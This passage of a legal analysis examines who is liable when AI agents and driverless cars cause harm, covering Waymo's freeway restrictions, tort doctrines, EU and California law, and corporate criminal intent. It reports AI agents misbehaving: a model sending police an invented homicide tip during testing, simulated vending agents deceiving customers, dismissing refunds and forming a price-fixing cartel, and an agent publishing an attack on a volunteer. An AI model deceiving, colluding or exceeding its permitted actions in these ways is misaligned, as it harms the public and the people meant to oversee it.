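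A permit restriction comes after something has gone wrong. Since July 2026, local emergency officials in California have also been able to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. They do this by geofencing, which means drawing a boundary on a digital map and sending it to the companies.

Cars outside the boundary must stay out until the incident is over, and cars already inside must leave. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a request that the manufacturer tell its fleet, within two minutes, to leave or avoid the area. In Maxwell's stricter version, companies must clear their cars from the area within two minutes. The difference matters on a blocked street, where a company could send the instruction in seconds but the car could still be stuck behind a fire engine ten minutes later.

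According to a department statement in Sierra Daily News, the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit after a breach, depending on the circumstances, but no penalty is automatic. Companies must also staff an emergency line that connects police and firefighters to a remote operator within 30 seconds.

For a fire or a flooded street, a message from officials is a better tool than a ticket, because it covers every car a company has in the area and officials don't need to prove that any car broke a rule. It would have been less useful on Interstate 280, where the obstruction moved with the police cars. In that situation, the car itself has to recognise what the police are doing.

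The system also depends on someone at the company acting on what officials send. If a company went bankrupt and its staff left while its cars were still running, officials could send a boundary, but nobody would relay it to the cars. Police could still tow them, as they could any other abandoned vehicle.

### Does a record of violations matter more than a fine?

The freeway order gives some support to Phil Ting's preference for information over fines. Groveman's explanation relied on "recurring" entries into construction zones and on the fact that the measures taken after the May incidents had failed. If the Burlingame closure had been Waymo's first, the DMV would have found it harder to present it as proof of a continuing hazard.

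But much of that record came from sources other than police paperwork. In May a passenger posted a video on X of a Waymo speeding through construction cones, and in November a motorist filmed the car on Interstate 280. Waymo had to describe the earlier incidents in its federal recall filing. California might have reached the same decision without the notice law, although notices could matter more for violations that nobody films and that don't lead to a recall.

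A long record can also have no visible effect. In August 2026, after the spring incidents and 8,309 parking tickets, another state regulator allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. The regulator was the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry paying passengers, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Its decision may have been reasonable, since parking in a tour-bus bay is a nuisance and Waymo had just updated its software to deal with the construction zones.

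So a record of violations matters when it reaches someone who can restrict the company and considers them serious. Even then, eleven incidents could indicate a dangerous system or a rare failure, depending on how many closed lanes the cars encountered and avoided, and the public reports don't give that number.

### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo responds to criticism of its driving by saying that its cars crash much less often than people do. Potter cites the company's claims that its cars, when driving without a human at the wheel, had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human-driven vehicles. Waymo also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody was hurt at Burlingame.

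If the crash figures are even roughly right, they are a strong argument against taking all the cars off the road. Some passengers would go back to human drivers, and some of those drivers would crash. The DMV's order loses less of the safety benefit than a full suspension would, because it doesn't restrict Waymo's service on city streets.

The figures are a weaker answer to the freeway order itself. A fleet's average over all its driving can look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly. Public freeway rides had also been running for only about a year, with a long interruption. Crash counts leave out near misses too. When a car drives at speed through a lane closure, the workers on foot behind the cones are most at risk, but that danger doesn't show up in crash statistics until a car hits one of them. Waymo acknowledged in its own summer filing that driving at speed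 in a construction zone makes collisions more likely.

The industry has been less hostile to the new rules than one might expect. In April Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the rules gave companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". Companies that want to put thousands more cars on the road may well care more about whether regulation is predictable than whether it is lenient.

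### Why permits work on driverless fleets

A company must apply for the state's permission before it can legally operate driverless taxis in California. It usually starts by testing with a driver on board, then tests without one, and then moves to commercial service. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have permission to test with a driver, six have permission to test without one, and Waymo is the only driverless-car company with a permit for commercial deployment.

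This makes the DMV's job easier than a prosecutor's. The DMV has to show that the company no longer meets the conditions of its permit, while a prosecutor would have to show that it committed an offence under rules that mostly refer to a human driver. The DMV already knows who holds the permit, and the holder has promised to follow the rules. The company loses income every day that a restriction lasts, so nobody has to collect a fine from it. It also controls the software in every car, so an order to one company can change the behaviour of thousands of vehicles overnight.

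The power's effect depends on the regulator's willingness to use it. The DMV let Waymo return to the freeways in the summer with software that proved inadequate, and acted in November after cars had again driven into places where people were working. A regulator that depends on a company for technical data may also struggle to judge whether the next fix is better.

Permits work for driverless fleets because police can keep unauthorised cars off the road. The person who set up the MJ Rathbun agent didn't need a regulator's permission, so there was no permit to restrict when the agent misbehaved.

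## When must the company behind an agent pay for the harm it does?

The California DMV can keep Waymo's cars off a freeway, but it can't make Waymo compensate people the cars injure. Someone who is injured or loses money because of an AI agent must bring a civil claim and show why the company behind the agent is legally responsible. The main grounds are vicarious liability, negligence, product liability, and strict liability for dangerous activities or animals. All are much older than AI, and each is hard to apply for a different reason when nobody was directing the software at the time.

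A hypothetical flood illustrates the differences. A woman owns a holiday flat in Truckee, a ski town in the California mountains. A small software firm sells her a subscription to an agent that controls the heating and runs on a large AI company's language model. She tells the agent to keep the bills as low as possible. One January night, with the flat empty and a hard frost forecast, the agent turns the heating off. A pipe bursts, and the water does $30,000 of damage to the flat below, whose owner has never dealt with the woman or either company. The AI company is the developer, the software firm is the deployer, and the woman is the user.

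### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for somebody else's wrong. The claimant has to show that an employee, or in some cases another kind of agent, committed a wrong such as negligence in the course of his work. If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a cyclist while on his round, his employer pays even if it trained him well and checked his licence. This rule would help the neighbour in Truckee, who would not have to find a mistake that an engineer made months earlier.

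But no employee turned off the heating. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, concludes that the doctrine hits a "dead end" here. An employer can be liable on somebody's behalf only if a human is primarily responsible for the harm.

The wider law of agency, which governs one person acting for another, has the same difficulty. US courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of that law. Under the definition that Kolt quotes, one person must agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other must agree to do it. Software can't agree to anything, and under the Restatement a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, so the heating agent is closer to a tool than to an agent in the legal sense.

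*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, also considers whether an AI system could be a subagent, a helper that a company appoints to do its work for a client. It rejects the idea because a subagent must be personally liable to the client, and software has no assets to pay with. On this view, the company providing the service is the only plausible legal agent, and it is fully responsible for what its software does.

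Contracts cause less trouble. Baker McKenzie explains that under a federal law from 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect merely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. A company may also be bound by its agent's apparent authority if the company's words or conduct lead a customer to reasonably believe that the agent can, for example, grant refunds. The neighbour in Truckee had no contract with anyone, so neither rule helps her.

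### Applying the employer's rule by analogy

Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes holding the company behind an AI liable for it, much as an employer is liable for an employee. A court that accepted the analogy could ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it, and whether it was part of the job. For example, a human caretaker who turned off the heating in an empty flat before a hard frost would have been careless, so if an agent did the same, a neighbour harmed as a result would have a claim against whoever counted as its employer. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, goes further and proposes giving sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, arguing that the large body of existing law on agents and principals would then protect the people who use them or deal with them.

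Kolt warns that copying agency law too closely would reward companies for monitoring their software agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. This is a good reason to change the rule before applying it to software. A legislature could, for example, make a company liable for harm an agent does during any task the company gave it, however loosely the company supervised the work.

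It is harder to decide who the employer is. A delivery driver normally has one employer, but *Agents Aren't Agents* counts at least four parties who steer an AI agent: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and tools, and the user. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers who design and market agents "shadow principals" and argues that they influence an agent's behaviour throughout its use but fall outside the existing categories of agency law. In Truckee, the analogy would therefore establish that somebody should pay for the agent's carelessness, but not whether that is the owner upstairs or the firm that sold her the agent.

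### Mobley v. Workday

One US court has dealt with the lack of a human agent by treating the software's supplier as the agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

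Federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this could cover Workday, because its customers had allegedly handed it an employer's traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the next stage. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating this work to software and to a person. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

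Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical supplier that built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who used it. Without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Many cases involving AI agents could have a similar gap, where one company controls the design and another controls the use.

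In May 2025 the court let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, after he met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as a "low bar". In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. That June she also let claims under California's employment law go ahead. She held that Workday's liability under the state law would depend on its own conduct, not on whether its customers were liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In the latest development listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, on 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims.

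All these rulings concern whether the claims may proceed, and the court has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The reasoning also relies on statutes that mention agents and, for most of the surviving claims, do not require proof of intent. A neighbour with a flooded flat has no such statute to rely on. Still, the case weakens Clifford Chance's argument about the dead end, because a legal agent can be a company and there is usually a company between the software and its user.

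### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. She does not have to show that the software itself committed a legal wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The neighbour could use this rule to argue that the firm tested the heating agent badly, or that the owner should not have left it in charge during a frost.

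Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. This rule is easier to adapt to AI than vicarious liability, and Kolt suggests a comparable one for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told a customer. The customer had booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral after the airline's chatbot gave him inaccurate information about fares. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal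 considered the chatbot just a part of Air Canada's website. The case involved a chatbot rather than an AI agent, but companies with AI agents may be tempted to make the same argument.

A tribunal for small disputes ordered an airline to pay a man $650.88 because its chatbot had misinformed him, according to Thompson (2024), *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*. The Canadian law firm Lerners says the tribunal found that the airline owed the man a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that the man had relied on it and lost money. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were easy, with a known company, its own website and a customer who had relied on it. But the tribunal did not need a theory of artificial agency to decide the case. It looked at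 whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and found that it had not.

Autonomy causes more trouble for foreseeability. Conduct generally isn't negligent unless some harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts whether this limit suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. A lot depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Anyone who sells heating software for mountain homes can predict frozen pipes, even though nobody at the software firm predicted that its agent would turn off one customer's heating on a particular night. The MJ Rathbun episode would have been a harder case, because in February 2026 an operator could plausibly have argued that nobody expects a bug-fixing agent to publish an attack on a volunteer. The wide publicity the attack received has since weakened that argument.

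The standard of care is also uncertain. Agency law requires a human agent with special skills to use them. Kolt notes that, by analogy, courts might expect more from an AI agent built for a particular field than from a general-purpose one. This seems fair to the injured person, but it could discourage the developers with the most resources from building specialised agents and leave that work to companies with less money and less reliable products.

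### Product liability

A claimant can also argue that the agent was a defective product. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* illustrates three kinds of defect with driverless cars. A design defect might be an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do, a manufacturing defect might be a faulty sensor, and a warning defect might be a failure to disclose conditions the system can't handle. Some product claims require proof of carelessness, while strict liability claims do not.

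The Truckee agent may have had a design defect if an instruction to save money could override the minimum temperature needed to protect the pipes. The firm may also have failed to warn customers about using the agent in winter. A manufacturing defect would be harder to argue. It usually means that one item came off the production line different from the rest, and copies of software are normally identical. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, proposes treating flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. He thinks tort law needs targeted refinements for AI, not a fundamental overhaul.

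Product liability is hardest to apply to an agent that causes harm without being defective. An agent might manage heating better than most people and still make a terrible choice one night in ten thousand. If no safer design was available and the firm had warned customers about the risk, a US court might find no defect. Clifford Chance identifies the same gap in European law.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent case about automated driving, although a human was at the wheel. In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car had Autopilot, which can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

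In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, which gives a defence lawyer's perspective, reports that $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimant. The remaining $43 million or so was compensation. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

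Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that the case raised an old legal question about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. The court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla commercial that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there "only for legal reasons". A company that advertises its product as needing no supervision will have trouble blaming a customer who didn't supervise it. The same would apply to a company that sells a heating agent to the owners of empty flats.

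The verdict may not survive the appeal, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July 2026 urging the court to vacate the verdict. It objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury considered the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. However the court rules, the company behind a driverless taxi would have no driver to take the larger share of the blame.

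### The new EU directive

The European Union has a clearer rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, extends product liability to software and AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Clifford Chance explains that the producer of a defective AI system can be strictly liable for the harm it causes, as if it had sold a defective microwave oven. If the flood had happened in Innsbruck and the agent had gone on sale in 2027, the neighbour would have had to prove that the agent was defective, but not that anyone at the firm was careless.

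The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore help the Innsbruck neighbour but not the parts supplier whose customers cancelled their orders after the newsletter agent's false report.

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue AI developers, for example by presuming fault in some circumstances. Industry groups said it would overburden developers, and the Commission withdrew it. Someone who sues over a deployer's carelessness rather than a defective product therefore still depends on national law, and may have to prove what went wrong inside the company without having seen its records.

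### Dangerous activities and animals

A claimant who can prove neither carelessness nor a defect might argue for strict liability because the agent itself was dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, strict liability applies to an activity, such as blasting, that creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care and that is not in common use. Heating software would probably fail both parts of this test. Driverless cars are a better candidate while they are still uncommon, but the low crash rates that Waymo reports would make it hard to call them abnormally dangerous. Greenberg Traurig writes that some courts have imposed strict liability in cases about self-driving cars, but that legislatures have not adopted it.

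The rules on animals are a closer match because animals also act without instructions. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for any physical harm it does. Under the traditional US rule, a dog's owner is generally strictly liable only if she knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its first attack on a volunteer. If it had attacked a second volunteer in that time, its operator would have been much like the owner of a dog that had already bitten someone.

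A court would have to stretch the rule to cover damaged reputations and lost money, though, and it might have little reason to, because leaving an agent running after it has attacked someone is probably careless anyway. The comparison with animals matters more for a first attack. Someone would then have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a tiger or an ordinary dog, and the answer probably depends on what the agent can do.

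### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused. It does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for liability. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, which is more accurate than the sponsor's phrase "simple but powerful guardrail", quoted in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

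Under the statute, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also point to the fault of other people, as the California Legislature (2025) clarified in amendments on 2 September 2025. The software firm in Truckee could not argue that its agent had turned off the heating by itself, but it could make nearly the same point by arguing that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to do that. If judges readily accept such arguments, the ban will make little difference. It will matter more if they ask whether the general kind of harm, such as frozen pipes, was foreseeable and disregard the unusual way it came about.

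The statute applies to anyone who "used" the AI, so it covers the companies that built it and also the owner upstairs, who only subscribed to a heating service.

### Developer, deployer and user

With the software unavailable as a scapegoat, the three defendants in Truckee would blame one another.

| Defendant | Its argument | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company (developer) | It supplied a general-purpose model, and the software firm chose to connect it to a boiler | Its own tests had found that the model ignores safety limits when told to save money |
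| The software firm (deployer) | The model disobeyed a standing instruction to stay above 5°C, and the owner had told it to cut costs | The firm could have set the limit in the thermostat, where the model couldn't override it |
| The flat's owner (user) | She bought a service advertised as able to run the heating unattended | She ignored two frost warnings on her phone |

All three arguments could be partly true. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This is a sensible test, but here the two criteria favor holding different companies liable. The software firm could have prevented the flood most cheaply, by setting a minimum temperature in the thermostat, while the AI company has far more money. If a court gave too much weight to resources, whichever large developer had supplied the model would pay most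 of the damages, and the firms that build careless products on it would have less reason to improve them.

The outcome would depend heavily on records. Kolt points out that an agent can log its activities in more detail than any human employee would, and that developers can often read the intermediate reasoning it writes down. But that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data Disclosure* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. The neighbour in Truckee could face the same obstacle if she asked for the developer's safety tests.

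Contracts also affect who pays. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or send disputes to private arbitration. The owner upstairs probably accepted such terms, so she might have to pay the neighbour in full and recover only a few months' subscription fees from the firm. The neighbour accepted no terms and can sue all three. Clifford Chance describes a similar division in Japan, where the government's model contracts help AI developers and their customers decide who bears which risk but do not cover harm to third parties.

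### When there is no one to sue

Each of these claims requires a defendant who exists, can be found, and can pay. Even in the Truckee case, if the court put most of the blame on the software firm and the firm had since gone bankrupt, the neighbour might have to bear that share of the loss herself, unless local law makes the other defendants cover it. Compulsory insurance would help, but a small company can usually sell a heating agent without insurance.

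Shambaugh could not name MJ Rathbun's operator in a claim, but he could have considered suing the companies whose models the agent used. Under California's statute, the companies could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defense, but they could still have blamed the anonymous operator. If a court had assigned most of the fault to the operator, Shambaugh might have been unable to collect that share of the damages from anyone.

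One advantage of product liability when an agent's owner has died is that the manufacturer may still be in business. The supplier in the newsletter case could try suing the company that provided the language model. The supplier would have to identify a defect in a model that many other customers use without trouble, and a legal basis for recovering a purely financial loss. If the owner had assembled the rest of the agent himself from free software, there might be no other company to sue.

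## What happens to offences that require intent or knowledge?

A civil claimant can often recover damages by proving carelessness or a defect, but a prosecutor must generally prove both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, according to a Just Security guide to generative AI. When an AI agent acts on its own initiative, a prosecutor may be able to prove the act but find no human who had the required mental state. The lawyers Peterson and Nolette, in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, expect hard questions about whether the person behind a misbehaving agent can or should be criminally liable. These questions arise even when the company running the agent is known.

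### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the mental states of people who work for it. US federal courts do this broadly. The employee can be quite junior, but must be acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railway managers had paid illegal rebates to companies that shipped sugar. The Supreme Court upheld the railway's own conviction, attributing to it the acts and purposes of the managers it had authorised to set rates. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the case as rejecting the old doctrine that corporations could not commit crimes. A company can be convicted even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels although its purchasing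 agent had ignored instructions not to join a boycott of suppliers.

English courts traditionally attributed to a company only the intent and knowledge of its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant filled the shelf with full-price packets and the store manager failed to check. Tesco argued that it had taken proper precautions and that another person had made the mistake. The House of Lords agreed, because the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". Under this approach, a large company was harder to convict than a small one whose owner made every decision.

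Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the scope of their authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, which includes people well below board level. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a provision to extend the rule to all offences.

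A third method adds together what different employees know. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than that 31 times by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

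Critics object that a company could be convicted of knowing something that no person in it knew, merely because its departments didn't talk to each other. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to pool employees' knowledge in a civil case against the contractor SAIC over alleged false claims to the government. Even in the Bank of New England case, the jury had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, which pooled knowledge alone did not prove.

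The three methods differ in whose mind counts, but all of them need at least one human mind. The law regulates companies "by regulating the human agents through which they act" (*Law-Following AI*, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* concludes, for both the American and the English rule, that an AI "is not an employee, much less a senior manager". Pooling has the same problem, because it can only add up what employees know.

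### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time. The page contained no description of the killer, as Anthropic noted in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

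A human who typed those words after only reading the page could be prosecuted. Pennsylvania's statute on false reports makes it a misdemeanour for someone to pretend to give the police information about an offence when they "know" they have none. The act closely fits the offence, so a prosecution would depend on who knew there was no information to give.

The most obvious candidate is the model. It claimed to remember standing near a street where it had never been, and it referred to a description it had never read. Researchers could investigate whether anything inside the model represented the statement as false, but the answer would make no difference in court. As Mukherjee and Chang note, federal criminal law requires a legal "person" who can be charged, and software isn't one. The same is true in Pennsylvania.

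The people who ran the test are a more realistic target. They knew that the model was visiting live websites, and their instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the part of Anthropic's report that Bot Mutiny quotes. This suggests an oversight rather than knowledge that a false tip was on its way to the police.

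Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Some employees therefore knew for nine days that the police had a false tip in their records. The delay might deserve criticism, but it isn't the same offence as giving the police false information, which the model had done before any employee knew about the tip.

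So there is no guilty employee for the New York Central rule to apply to. Pennsylvania's rule for companies is even narrower. For an offence like this one, the board or a high-ranking manager must have authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Pooling what different employees knew doesn't help the prosecutor much either. One engineer might have known that the model could fill in forms, another that it would visit random sites, and a third that language models make things up. Together they would have known there was a risk of a false submission somewhere, which is much less than knowing that this tip was false.

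If the statute covered recklessness, the case would be closer. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody was aware of a substantial risk and took it without justification. The list of forbidden actions could help either side, since it shows that the testers considered the dangers and tried to prevent them. A repeat would be much harder to excuse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, so the company can no longer say that it hadn't considered the possibility. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

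The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge. The harm was small because the tip was treated as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases it found as minimal. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, the harm would have been greater, but that would not have changed whether anyone had the knowledge the offence requires.

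### Agents that lie and collude for profit

The Philadelphia tip served no obvious purpose, but in experiments by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, AI agents behaved more like ordinary white-collar criminals. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes how 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. The researchers told the agents to maximise profits and gave them no instructions about breaking rules.

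The agents found suppliers, negotiated wholesale prices and set retail prices. They also invented company policies to avoid processing returns and told customers that defects were normal variation. In some runs, four agents competed in the same market and could email one another. Three formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

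Each agent paid $2 a day plus a fee for the text it processed, so reasoning cost it money. Their reasoning logs show that some agents decided refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without reading them. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate and says the logs can sometimes be read as showing something like a guilty mind.

If three human sales managers had sent those emails, a US prosecutor could have charged their employers with price-fixing, which can carry very large fines. Under the New York Central rule, the managers' agreement would count as their companies' agreement. When AI agents send the same emails, the only human contribution might be an instruction to maximise profits, which most businesses give their managers. The prosecutor would then have no human agreement to attribute to the companies.

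These were simulations, and a model that can tell it is being tested might treat real customers differently. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced a decision. But the behaviour isn't confined to the models in the Harvard study. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that a newer model had set a record in a vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Companies that give an agent a profit target and no legal limits can no longer easily claim to be surprised by this behaviour.

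Existing law already covers some of these offences. US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a defendant who believes there is a high probability of wrongdoing and deliberately avoids confirming it can be convicted as if he knew. A manager who read one email about the Bay Street Triumvirate and then stopped opening the logs would risk conviction, but one who never looked at the logs and never suspected anything would not. This gives companies a reason to supervise less.

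### Judging the agent's conduct by an objective standard

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards, because they don't have intentions. Otherwise a business could escape rules that depend on intent by replacing a human employee with software. A court could hold the system's conduct to a standard of reasonable care, or treat the system as intending the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible.

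This is a strong argument in civil law, where courts routinely apply objective standards. It would also make the false tip easy to judge, because no reasonable person who had seen nothing would tell the police they remembered seeing a suspect.

In criminal cases, an objective standard would partly remove the distinction the Pennsylvania offence draws between people who lie to the police and people who are honestly mistaken. The injustice would be limited if the standard applied only to companies that use AI agents, since nobody would go to prison. But US courts could not presume the missing intent. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. A legislature that liked the proposal would do better to write a new offence based on careless use of an agent, with its own name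 and a lower penalty.

### Inferring fault from how the agent was built

Mukherjee and Chang keep the search for human fault but change the evidence. Their proposal, operational agency, is a way of examining an AI system after it has caused harm in order to learn about the people behind it. A court would look at three features of the system:

- how it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent
- how it predicts the results of its actions, as a proxy for foresight
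- what safeguards it has, as a proxy for the standard of care

The court would then place these findings in a diagram of who and what influenced the outcome. It would use the diagram to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and anyone who modified the system. The AI would not become a legal person or a defendant.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and very general, so the copying alone reveals little about the user's intentions. Evidence that the developer had rewarded the agent for gathering as much data as possible, or had removed a filter for protected material, would reveal more about the developer's intentions.

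In the Philadelphia case, this method would rightly lead investigators to ask why the instructions allowed form submissions and why nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. The answers might support a finding of carelessness, and evidence that managers had ignored internal warnings might even support a finding of recklessness. But evidence of weak safeguards would not prove that anyone knew the tip was false.

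The proxy for intent is the least convincing of the three. A developer may make an agent persistent so that it is useful, but the same persistence that helps it book a flight could lead it to deceive a supplier. A prosecutor would still have to connect the developer to the deception. The article's five case studies concern torts, civil rights, policing and a price-fixing cartel, and only the cartel case resembles an ordinary corporate crime. The proposal is therefore more useful for dividing blame between companies than for convicting one of them.

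### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to assess knowledge when a computer program made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the flow of market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether at a fallback price of about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

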